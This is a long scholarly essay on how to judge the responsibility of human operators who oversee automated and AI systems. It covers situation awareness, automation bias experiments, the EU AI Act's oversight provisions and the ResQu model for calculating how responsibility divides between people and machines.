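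An air crash shows how they differ. On 8 January 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737 flying from London to Belfast. The aircraft shook and the cockpit smelled of burning. The pilots decided that the right engine was at fault and shut it down. The shaking stopped, which seemed to confirm their choice. About 20 minutes after the blade broke, the left engine failed as they were coming in to land, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died.

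| Level | What the pilots needed | What it settles in a formal model |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | to notice the high reading on the left engine's vibration gauge | which states they can tell apart |
| Comprehension | to realise that the left engine was the damaged one | whether they know that the state is dangerous |
| Projection | to foresee that shutting down the right engine would leave them with only the damaged one | whether they know which action prevents the harm |

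To meet the epistemic condition, an operator needs comprehension to know what is at stake and projection to know what she can do about it. Both usually depend on perception.

A standard formal model assumes that every agent knows the model itself, including what each action leads to. An operator who can tell a hazardous state from a safe one therefore automatically understands the hazard and knows the remedy. To represent an operator who sees a hazard but misunderstands it, the modeller has to build the misunderstanding into the states. If a driver sees a stationary lorry but doesn't know that her car will fail to brake for it, the model needs two states that she cannot tell apart, one in which the car will brake and one in which it won't.

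Some critics think Endsley's levels oversimplify, because people's expectations also guide where they look. The Kegworth air crash supports this criticism. According to the British accident investigators, the captain reasoned from his knowledge of the aircraft's air conditioning that the smoke came from the right engine, and neither pilot took in the readings on the engine instruments before acting. The levels are still useful here even if people don't reach them in sequence, because an investigator can ask whether the operator had each kind of knowledge without deciding how she acquired it.

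### Knowing that something would help, and knowing what

Suppose the pilots had been unable to read the gauges.

| | Left engine damaged | Right engine damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the left engine | safe landing | crash |
| Shut down the right engine | crash | safe landing |

They would have known that one of the two actions would save the aircraft, but not which one. The difference lies in the order of two phrases:

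- She knows *that* some action would help if, in every state she considers possible, there is an action that prevents the harm.
- She knows *which* action would help if there is an action that, in every state she considers possible, prevents the harm.

Logicians distinguish knowing that some action would help (*de dicto* knowledge) from knowing which action would help (*de re* knowledge). An operator can be responsible for choosing the wrong action only if she has *de re* knowledge. A pilot who knows only that some action would help has to guess, and blaming her for a wrong guess would be blaming her for bad luck. Stricter definitions of responsibility include the same requirement, because they test uniform strategies from every state the agent cannot rule out. A uniform strategy prescribes the same action in all states the agent cannot tell apart.

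Knowing that some action would help still matters, because it gives a pilot a reason to find out which one. The plan "read the vibration gauges, then shut down the engine that is vibrating" works whichever engine has failed, so a pilot who knows the plan knows how to help before she knows which engine to shut down. The real pilots had readable gauges and time to check them, so not knowing which engine had failed doesn't by itself excuse them.

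Gauges can be wrong, so a pilot who follows them doesn't strictly know which engine to shut down, just as the drone operator couldn't be certain that her alarm was true. If the gauges are right 95% of the time, the pilot should still act on them, and it would be unfair to blame her when they are wrong.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer can intervene only if she understands when action is needed and has the control to carry it out. If a machine can be stopped safely, that is nearly enough, because she can stop it without knowing what is wrong. With an aircraft in flight or a bleeding patient, she must also know what to do. A doctor, for example, may be sure that an AI system's diagnosis is wrong without knowing the right one.

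### Freezing the simulation

Researchers can find out what an operator knows by interrupting her. In the best-known method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they freeze a simulation at moments she can't predict and ask what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. They compare her answers with those of experts who have full information. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley reported two studies of this technique and concluded that the interruptions did not disturb normal performance.

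In an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), researchers ask questions while the task continues, leave the displays visible and time the answers. SAGAT better measures what an operator knew, while SPAM comes closer to measuring what she *should* have known, because she can score well on information that she hasn't memorised but can find quickly.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) summarises 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. SAGAT has the most evidence behind it. It detected an expected difference in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. The figure for SPAM was 64%. These figures come from a review by Endsley, who devised SAGAT. They show that SAGAT can distinguish between groups or designs, which is easier than measuring one person accurately.

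Asking people to rate their own awareness of a situation is a poor way to measure it. Most studies found no significant correlation between self-ratings and answers to direct questions about the situation. Self-ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload, and people who have just done well tend to rate themselves higher. An operator who says after an accident that she knew, or didn't know, what was happening may therefore be sincerely mistaken.

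Researchers have also looked for physical signs of awareness. Eye tracking captures only perception, because a person can look at a gauge without understanding it. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, recorded brain activity from 29 people with scalp electrodes and from 24 with near-infrared light, because researchers can't pause a real flight to ask questions.

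### Out of the loop

People who hand a task to a machine and then have to take it back often do worse than people who did the task all along. Human-factors researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop* performance problem. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris studied it with a navigation task. Participants made decisions alone or with an expert system, at several levels of automation, and then the expert system failed. Low awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Automation had little effect on participants' perception of the basic facts, but it lowered their comprehension of what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris thought this was probably because participants had shifted from working out the answer to passively receiving it.

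Later results are less consistent. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes 30 people doing a simulated control task under several levels of automation, which occasionally failed. Automating the actions improved performance while the automation worked but made recovery worse when it failed. Operators' awareness was higher when the machine chose between options. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* calls the results of the few systematic studies "somewhat mixed". So an investigator can't assume that more automation left an operator less aware, because the effect depends on which part of the job was automated.

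In a driving simulator study that Merat and Louw describe, an extra task made drivers slower to recover. But watching the road isn't always enough to prevent a crash. Merat and Louw also cite an experiment by Victor and colleagues (2018), in which 76 people supervised a highly reliable car on a test track until it failed to avoid a rubbish bag or a stationary car in its lane. Although the researchers had explained the system's limits, 21 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. They perceived it, but many apparently expected the car to deal with it, which is a failure of projection.

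Rebuilding awareness also takes time. In a laboratory experiment, participants watched traffic videos of different lengths and then reconstructed the scene by placing cars on a screen. Their accuracy about the number of cars improved with longer videos and levelled off at between 7 and 12 seconds. Ten seconds' notice would therefore be about enough for a driver to know how many cars are nearby, but judging whether it is safe to change lanes requires knowing more than that.

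Designers can reduce the problem. According to the National Academies, AI that helps people understand events is the least likely to put them out of the loop. AI that recommends decisions may help if people can easily see what the recommendation is based on.

### Whose choice caused the ignorance?

An operator who didn't know what was happening may still be to blame for not knowing. The philosopher Holly Smith discussed this *culpable ignorance* in 1983, using the example of a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know the danger, but would have if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith separates the harmful act from the earlier "benighting" act that left him ignorant, which here is his failure to read the journal.

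Gideon Rosen argues that this reasoning leads to a regress. If the doctor didn't realise that he ought to read the journal, we can blame him for not reading it only if that ignorance was also his fault, and so on. The chain ends only where somebody knowingly did wrong, and since we can rarely be sure that anybody did, Rosen thinks we can rarely be confident in blaming people. William FitzPatrick replies that the chain can stop earlier, at any point where we could reasonably have expected the person to do better, whether or not they noticed they were falling short.

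The "should have known" standard in the epistemic condition agrees with FitzPatrick's view. That seems right for professional operators. They learn in training which checks they are required to make, so we can usually say what it was reasonable to expect of them.

For an operator, the chain often leads to someone else's choice:

- *She looked away.* If she was reading messages on her phone, the choice was hers. If the deployer had given her a second screen to watch, the choice was largely the deployer's. In a level 3 car she was free to look away, so her ignorance leads back to whoever decided how the car would alert her.
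- *Nobody trained her.* Gaube and colleagues hold that organisations must designate and train people for oversight. A deployer that fails to do so answers for the resulting ignorance. The operator shares the blame if she knew that she was unprepared and could have refused the shift without an unreasonable loss.
- *The display was poor.* The manufacturer designed it and the deployer chose to use it. The operator is at fault only if she ignored something that the display showed clearly enough.
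- *The machine changed.* Merat and Louw point out that manufacturers can alter a car's behaviour with a software download, so drivers have to revise their understanding of it. Richard and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI agents that store memories, since such an agent may behave differently from one week to the next without any announced update. An operator whose knowledge was correct last month isn't at fault for relying on it if nobody told her about the change.

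Formal models can help with this search. The analyst looks for an earlier moment when somebody had a strategy to ensure that the operator would know in time which action to take, then asks whether that person knew, or should have known, that the operator would need this knowledge. This procedure is a reconstruction. It can identify several people, and an earlier choice by the deployer doesn't rule out the operator's responsibility for a later one.

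At least three parties were partly responsible for the shutdown of the wrong engine in the Kegworth air crash. The pilots throttled back an engine within seconds, before they had taken in the instrument readings, and the investigators criticised them for it. The airline had moved them to a new version of the 737 after a one-day audiovisual course, without practice in a simulator. The manufacturer had replaced the needles on the engine gauges with short lights around the edge of each dial, which are easier to miss. The investigators nevertheless gave the shutdown of the wrong engine as the cause, and the airline later dismissed both pilots, although they deserved only part of the blame.

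### From averages to one person at one moment

Most of this evidence describes groups, whereas responsibility concerns one person at one moment. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports a study of nursing students in which Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a test's questions measure the same thing, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. In standard test theory, the margin of error around one person's score is 1.96 × √(1 − alpha) standard deviations. This is about 1.6 standard deviations either way for an alpha of 0.37 and 1.0 for an alpha of 0.72, so a student with an average score might actually be among the best or the worst. Averaging the scores of 30 students reduces the margin to less than 0.3 standard deviations, even at the lower alpha. A test can therefore be precise enough to compare two displays but too imprecise to determine what one operator knew.

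An investigator cannot tell from the outcome whether an operator understood the situation, because some people who understand it still fail and others succeed by luck. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

Group results help establish what an operator *should* have known, because that depends on what we can expect of people in her position. If more than a quarter of drivers hit an object they are looking at, even after hearing an explanation of the car's limits, such a crash is weak evidence that the driver was unusually careless. But the figure doesn't show whether a particular driver thought the car would stop.

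After a crash, investigators have to reconstruct what the driver knew. An eye tracker may show that she looked at the lorry, and the car's recorder may show that she never braked. These records don't establish whether she trusted the car to brake or saw the danger and froze. Asking her may help, but knowing the outcome may change how she remembers what she knew at the time.

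## Does predictable over-reliance on automation excuse the operator or count against her?

An operator can have the right information on her screen and still act on the machine's wrong answer. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept automated output, or to stop checking it, when they should question it. A related term, *complacency*, means watching a machine too little because it usually works. An operator makes a *commission error* when she follows wrong advice and an *omission error* when she misses a problem that the machine didn't report. Experiments show roughly how often groups of people make these errors. This makes it harder to judge one operator, because it suggests both that her error was an ordinary human one and that she and her employer could have foreseen it.

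### How often people over-rely

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

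The aid gave no alert during six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions, and students followed 3.92 of them (65%), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall (89 against 84), so relying on it was mostly sensible.

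Professionals make commission errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These figures don't compare aided with unaided readers, so part of each drop comes from losing correct help. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered their accuracy below baseline.

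*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared West Point cadets with the general public, found less over-reliance. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. If the 9% is a share of all trials, including those with correct advice, the public followed incorrect advice in more than 9% of the trials where they received it. The experiment tested only commission errors.

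*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without such evidence had experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine that found the bias recruited online workers, who had no stake in the task and earn more by working fast. A few studies of experts on realistic tasks also found the bias, but it was much weaker. An investigator should therefore compare a professional operator with other professionals doing their own job, not with students or online workers.

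### What warnings and accountability change

In a second experiment, Skitka put 144 students in the same simulator, alone or in pairs. The first group was told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and the second that they must. The third group was also told that they must check, and was taught about the two kinds of error and how to prevent them. Out of six wrong instructions, the groups followed 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 on average, respectively.

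Only the lesson about the errors made a significant difference, and students who had it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The lesson did not reduce omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error.

Holding people accountable for the result has mixed effects. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested airline-style automation on pilots and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who *felt* accountable did check more, but this was a post hoc finding, and careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more encouraging result from 52 students identifying targets in a simulated combat task. Students made more errors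 with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but not when they were held accountable.

Changing the task seems more promising. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people over-rely less if they must decide before seeing the machine's recommendation. Explanations help when they make checking the recommendation easier than doing the whole task. Otherwise, they can make over-reliance worse.

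In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. They were less likely to correct a wrong figure if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### The excuse, the charge and the case against the deployer

The argument for excusing the operator has three premises:

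1. We may blame someone for an error only if she had a fair opportunity to avoid it.
2. If most careful people would have made the same error in her place, she had no fair opportunity.
3. Most careful people would have made it.

Even if most people would make the same error, it may still be fair to expect the operator to avoid it. Many drivers speed, and nearly all of them could slow down. Skitka's students could have avoided each commission error by reading a gauge. But people find it hard to keep checking for hours when the check is nearly always unnecessary. The excuse is strong if avoiding the error would have taken unbroken vigilance, and much weaker if something unusual gave the operator a reason to look.

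The charge against her runs:

1. She knew that people tend to over-rely on aids like hers.
2. She could have guarded against doing so.
3. She chose not to.
4. Someone who foresees a harm and does nothing to prevent it is reckless, and therefore to blame.

The last premise follows Devitt (2022), who counts people as reckless if they foresee a harm and do nothing, and as negligent if they fail to consider that it is likely. Few over-reliant operators are reckless in this sense. They don't usually decide to stop paying attention, and an operator can know that people tend to over-rely without realizing that she is doing it now. Negligence describes most of these cases better. But an operator can decide on a routine in advance, such as judging each case before she reads the machine's answer. If she has time for the routine, knows why it matters and abandons it to finish early, she comes close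 to the original charge.

A third argument puts the fault on the deployer:

1. The deployer could foresee that its operators would miss a share of the machine's errors.
2. It could have reduced that share at reasonable cost.
3. It did not.
4. So it is at fault for the harm that better arrangements would have prevented.

The deployer can foresee misses more easily than an operator can because it sees the whole group. Suppose its software makes 50 dangerous errors a year and operators miss 60% of them. The deployer can expect 30 misses, although no operator can tell which will be hers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that users bear almost all the burden of overseeing AI agents, while the people who build and deploy the agents control what users would need, such as better interfaces, rotation and training. Devitt makes a similar point about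 soldiers, distinguishing "bad apples" who mean harm from good ones whom a military has "cooked" by putting them in an untenable position.

The premise about reasonable cost needs evidence in each case. For example, a deployer that added a second operator and a "Verify" prompt would have paid for two measures that had no effect in Skitka's experiment. The argument rules out blaming the operator alone, which would make her a moral crumple zone, but it doesn't clear her.

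### One landing, varied three ways

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone reports a garden clear and lands ten seconds later unless the operator aborts. A small child is lying in the long grass. If the operator looks at the camera image for three seconds, she has a 90% chance of seeing the child. She glances at it instead, as most of her colleagues do after months of correct reports, and a glance gives her a 40% chance. She misses the child, and the drone lands on him.

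Suppose first that nobody warned the operator about over-reliance and that she had time to look properly. The predictability of over-reliance then excuses her to some extent, because most of her colleagues would have missed the child too, but not fully, because three seconds of attention would probably have saved him. Predictability does not count against her unless her training should have made the danger obvious. The deployer is plainly at fault if it never tested how its operators behave when the software is wrong.

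**If the operator was warned**, she had the knowledge that the charge against her requires. How much that adds to her blame depends on whether warnings work. If warned operators look properly nine times out of ten, her glance is hard to defend. If they mostly keep glancing, as the experiments give some reason to fear, the warning changed what she knew more than what she was likely to do. A deployer that only warned her hasn't met its own duty.

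**She had no time to check.** Suppose landings come so quickly that she has one second for each picture. She could do no more than glance at each one, so the charge fails even if someone warned her. This excuse doesn't depend on statistics about other people. Nearly all the fault lies with the deployer that set the pace, unless she could have slowed the landings and didn't.

Suppose she had the full ten seconds but was watching a video on her phone, the kind of distraction at issue in the Uber crash in Tempe. The excuse no longer applies, because it covers only careful people. She is at fault for the lapse whatever the outcome. Whether the lapse caused the injury depends on what she would normally have done without the phone. If she would have glanced like everyone else, she would still have had a 60% chance of missing the child, compared with 10% if she would have looked for three seconds.

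### Normal compared with whom?

Some formal models of causation and blame build in this question. They compare what happened with what would have happened if the person had behaved normally, and the modeller has to say what "normally" means. In a simple version, reconstructed here, an operator's *excess risk* is

P(miss | what she did) − P(miss | normal behaviour).

Three candidates for normal behaviour in the drone case are the average operator, who glances and misses 60% of children; the written rule, "look at every picture for three seconds", which leaves 10%; and an ideal operator, who studies the picture for the whole ten seconds and misses, say, 2%. In percentage points, the excess risk is:

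| What she did | Average operator | Written rule | Ideal operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| glanced | 0 | 50 | 58 |
| looked for three seconds, still missed the child | −50 | 0 | 8 |
| watched her phone | 40 | 90 | 98 |

The facts stay the same across each row, but the operator who glanced ranges from blameless to badly at fault depending on the standard. Only the phone user fares badly under every standard.

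Each standard can mislead. If operators are judged against the average operator, a deployer that exhausts its whole staff lowers the standard, and every operator's excess risk falls to zero even as their work gets worse. This may be fair to the operators, but the deployer must not benefit from it, so its conduct should be compared separately with that of a careful deployer. If operators are judged against an ideal operator, they are blamed for ordinary human limits. With a written rule, operators at least have notice of what is expected, but the deployer writes the rule and can write one that nobody could keep for a whole shift. In Skitka's experiment, students told they must check did not do significantly better than those told they could check.

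The fairest standard for judging an operator seems to be a written rule that the deployer has tested on trained operators working at the pace of the real job. If 95% of them follow the rule, breaking it is good evidence of fault. Breaking it is weaker evidence if only half of them follow it, because the rule then mainly reflects what the deployer hoped operators would do.

The strategic logics come close to assuming the ideal operator implicitly. The strategy "look at every picture for three seconds" is uniform and short, so in most of these logics a person who can follow it once can follow it 200 times in a row. A budget of actions, as in HumanATL, could set a limit if someone measured how much attention operators have.

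### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring or criminal proceedings, explicitly names automation bias. It requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. The clause places no duty on the overseer.

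Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this division doesn't match the causes of the bias. Providers control the interface and the instructions, while deployers control workload, training and the working environment. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles, read together, plausibly oblige deployers to raise awareness of the bias too, to the extent that they control its causes.

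Awareness is also a modest goal. In Skitka's experiment it reduced commission errors but not omission errors, so a provider that only issues a notice may leave much of the problem in place. Laux and Ruschemeier argue for reading the Act as requiring measures that make the bias less likely. They also warn of overcorrection, in which overseers reject good output, which harms the deployer and the people whom the decisions affect.

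A notice about automation bias can hurt the operator it is meant to protect. Once she has signed it, her employer can use it to show that she knew of the danger, which the charge against her requires. But the notice is weak evidence that she could have resisted the bias.

Amendments to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delay the duties for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a note by the law firm Abreu Advogados, adds that organisations must still promote knowledge of AI among their staff but no longer have to ensure a specific level of it.

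Even with the duties in force, it will be hard to prove that automation bias caused a particular error, because a single decision rarely reveals a bias. An operator who pleads automation bias as an excuse has the same problem, since she can show that people in her position often over-rely on automation but not that this is why she missed the child. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who review the working conditions, using records such as the times of overseers' decisions. For the drone operator, those times would show whether the pace of landings ever left her three seconds to look.

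## How can responsibility be divided by calculation between people and machines?

The decision records that Laux and Ruschemeier want experts to review could also show how closely an operator's choices follow the machine's. Several research groups have proposed ways to calculate each party's contribution from such records or from a model of the situation. Most of these methods measure causal responsibility, not fault, so their results differ from the percentages juries assign after an accident, as in the lawsuits and causal models that followed crashes like Uber's in Tempe.

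### The ResQu measure

The best-developed proposal comes from Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. It uses *entropy*, which measures how uncertain a result is. A result with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain result has an entropy of 0. In general,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over the possible values of Z. The *conditional entropy* H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about Z once Y is known.

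Let Z be the action that the person and the machine end up taking, and let Y be everything on the machine's side, including what it sensed, how it analysed this and which action it preferred. The person's responsibility is then

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

If Y settles what happens, the score is 0. If knowing Y doesn't help to predict what happens, the score is 1.

Suppose an alarm sounds before half of a robot's reversals, and the operator decides each time whether to stop the robot. Five operators would score as follows:

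| What the operator does | H(Z\|Y) | H(Z) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| always follows the alarm | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ignores the alarm and tosses a coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| follows the alarm but overrides it a random 10% of the time | 0.47 | 1 | 0.47 |
| always does the opposite of what the alarm indicates | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| always stops the robot | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The 0.47 comes from −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9. An operator who ignores the alarm but watches a good camera would score less than 1, because her decisions and the alarm would both tend to track whether somebody is behind the robot.

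Random overriding doesn't seem to deserve any credit. If the alarm is always right, every override is a mistake, yet an operator who overrides it at random scores 0.47 and one who never overrides it scores 0. The score makes more sense as a measure of influence, since random overrides do change what the robot does. But it doesn't measure the operator's share of the harm. With a perfect alarm, she causes all of the errors, and the formula combines them with the 90% of cases in which she and the alarm agreed.

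The score also depends on how often the alarm sounds. If it sounds before only one reversal in 100, the operator who still overrides it 10% of the time scores 0.95, double her earlier score, because she now causes most of the robot's stops.

A competent operator can also score 0 for responsibility. If she and the alarm both detect people perfectly, they always agree, so the alarm's output fully predicts her decisions, even though she would have made the same ones without it. Douer and Meyer measure a person's *unique* contribution, and hers would rise above 0 only if the alarm began to fail.

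### What the model assumes

Douer and Meyer consider an autonomous weapon that sorts whatever it detects into targets and "noise", meaning things that only resemble targets. A person makes the final decision to engage. They describe both the person and the machine with signal detection theory, which characterizes a detector by its *sensitivity*, or how well it can tell targets from noise, and its *threshold*, or how strong the evidence must be before it reports a target. A rational person lowers her threshold when the machine reports a target and raises it when the machine doesn't.

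In their numerical example, a fifth of the things detected are targets. The results depend mainly on the ratio between the two sensitivities:

- If the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, her responsibility is below 20%, and above three times it is close to zero.
- If the machine's sensitivity is less than a third of hers, she has almost all the responsibility.
- If they are equally good, she has about 40–60%, and if they are equally poor, 60–80%, because a poor machine gives her little reason to change her mind.

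The person's responsibility score is also higher if she and the machine's designers weigh errors differently. With a machine three times as sensitive as she is, her score is under 10% when her threshold matches the machine's, but rises to 40–50% when the two differ more than tenfold. She then has a reason to discount the machine's advice, even though it is more sensitive.

An operator in the loop, who confirms the machine's actions, and an operator on the loop, who can veto them, can receive identical responsibility scores because the same flow of information describes both. The model leaves out time, so it also leaves out the requests an operator misses, which are the main practical difference between confirming and vetoing.

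The general formula needs only the probabilities of the events, but these must be stable over time. This excludes an operator who is still learning or getting tired. The weapon example also assumes that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is, shares its designers' values and has information unrelated to the machine's. These assumptions remove most of the problem with random overriding, because a rational operator overrides the machine only when her own evidence justifies it.

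Douer and Meyer conclude that demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", since the person may contribute almost nothing. That is a good argument against a policy that requires only that somebody be present. But a low score doesn't show that people lack control altogether. The designers who set the machine's threshold and the commander who chose where to use it also influence Y, and the formula counts their contribution as the machine's. A drone that lands safely because engineers built it well may be under meaningful human control even if its operator scores 0.

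### What people did in the laboratory

People don't use machines as the rational model prescribes. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports an experiment in which 60 students played quality inspectors. Each trial showed a rectangle that represented an item. Defective items tended to be taller than intact ones, but their heights overlapped. A red or green light showed a classification system's verdict. The experimenters varied the overlap to make the task hard for half the students and easier for the rest. Every student did 50 practice trials and 50 scored trials with a good system, and the same number with a poor one.

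The model's predictions for a rational person and the responsibility calculated from students' actual choices were:

| Student's ability | System's ability | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| poor | poor | 69% | 77% |
| poor | good | 12% | 46% |
| good | poor | 87% | 85% |
| good | good | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap is in the second row, where students who were bad at the task kept overriding a system that was good at it. The students and the system together had a sensitivity of 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3, so the students would have done better by following the light. The extra 34 percentage points of responsibility came from overrides that made the results worse. This is a milder form of the random overrider's problem, and it arose because the students overestimated their own ability.

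A second experiment gave 30 students the hard version of the task and two good systems. One used the same threshold as the students. The other was set to be much more cautious about missing defects, so it showed red for 80% of items, only about half of which were defective. The model predicted 12% human responsibility with the matching system and 73% with the cautious one, while the measured values were 43% and 85%. As predicted, the students took over more from the able but overcautious system, and they again interfered too much with a good one.

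Across the six conditions, predicted and measured responsibility had a correlation of 0.98. They rose and fell together but were not necessarily equal, and the correlation is based on six averages from a simple task.

Students' ratings of their own responsibility also correlated strongly with the measured values (0.94). However, a further analysis suggested that students based these ratings mainly on how good they thought the system was, and less on how much they had contributed. Operators' accounts of their own responsibility may therefore reflect their opinion of the machine more than their contribution.

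### Actors, observers and a dairy

After an accident, other people usually judge the operator. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) repeated the hard version of the inspection task with 30 pairs of students. One student in each pair made the decisions while the other sat behind and watched. Both then rated the decision-maker's responsibility from 1 to 7.

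| | Poor system | Good system |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility measured from behaviour | 81% | 49% |
| Average rating by the student who decided | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Average rating by the observer | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Observers distinguished less between the two systems than the deciders did, so they underestimated how much the good system had changed the deciding student's job. Their ratings were not higher overall. When asked which system the deciding student had relied on more, the deciders named the good one much more firmly than the observers did.

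The students who made the decisions were also biased. They rated the poor system's ability below their own, although the experimenters had made the two equal. Observers who saw that system first tended to rate it slightly above the student using it. When both perform badly, users tend to blame the machine, while observers tend to blame the user.

Managers may judge more harshly than students. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studies an Israeli dairy with 30 milk containers. When a sensor reports that a container is empty, the control-room operator starts an automatic wash. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports a full container as empty. If the operator acts on the false report, detergent ruins the milk.

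The alert is right 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that they could judge a container's state correctly 90% of the time from memory. Suppose an operator suspects that the container is still full. There remains a 99.775% chance that it is empty. Washing a full container costs 5,040 shekels on average, and climbing up to check one that turns out to be empty costs 750, so the expected costs are about

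- 0.00225 × 5,040 = 11 shekels for washing it at once;
- 0.99775 × 750 = 748 shekels for checking first.

The best policy is therefore to obey every alert. An operator who follows it has a ResQu score of 0.

Five staff members judged three invented incidents. In one, a shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier and was out of the room when a false alert came. The operator washed the container at once and lost 10,000 shekels' worth of production. Among the participants, the supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the finance chief, quality manager and production worker largely agreed. Only the control-room operator thought his responsibility was low. In another incident, an operator went to check, the alert was true, and the check cost 750 shekels. The supervisor, finance chief and production worker also held him responsible for that loss.

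These answers came from five people at one factory, and Douer and colleagues call them anecdotal. They compare the pattern to the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and neglect their situation. The comparison seems right for the operator who was criticised for checking after others had been criticised for not checking.

The supervisor's complaint in the first incident, that the operator could have called him, is harder to dismiss. A container lasts about four hours, so an alert half an hour after filling was much more likely to be false than an average one. Checking is worth its cost once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13% (750 divided by 5,790), and a phone call would have cost almost nothing. The calculation uses the average alert and gives the operator only two options. The score of 0 is correct for that model,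 but it doesn't show that the operator had no reason to call.

Other evidence suggests that blame depends on norm violations. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham presented 628 people in three studies with stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a person and a machine both acted autonomously. Participants blamed whichever agent violated a norm, and they blamed people and machines to a similar extent for doing so. The more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. An entropy score does not account for norms, so it cannot be expected to match these judgements.

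### From averages to a single event

ResQu describes an operator's average contribution, but an inquiry usually concerns one decision. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had not acted on a warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign when they disregard a warning and the outcome is bad.

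The ResQu formula can be applied directly to records of many past decisions. For a single event, Douer and Meyer replace it with two other measures.

The first concerns information. It compares three estimates of the probabilities: one based only on what the machine reported, one based only on what the person observed, and one that combines both correctly. Writing D for the distance between two sets of probabilities (they use the Jensen–Shannon distance), the person's share is

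D(combined, machine only) / [D(combined, machine only) + D(combined, person only)].

A person's share of the responsibility is 0 if her own observations added nothing to the machine's report, and 1 if the machine's report added nothing to her observations.

The other measure, *reasonableness*, rates the chosen action. It subtracts the expected value of the best action from that of the chosen action, then raises e to the power of the result. The best action scores 1, and much worse ones score close to 0.

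In one worked example, a fifth of items are signals, which ought to be accepted. The machine reports a signal, and its report alone would make a signal 72% likely. The person's own observation alone would make it 1% likely, and the two together make it 8% likely. She rejects the item, but it was a signal, and the mistake is costly. Her share of the information is 79%, so she contributed most to the decision. Her decision has a reasonableness of 1, meaning it was the right one on the evidence, although the same choice will turn out badly 8% of the time. Someone who looked only at the outcome and the disregarded warning would blame her.

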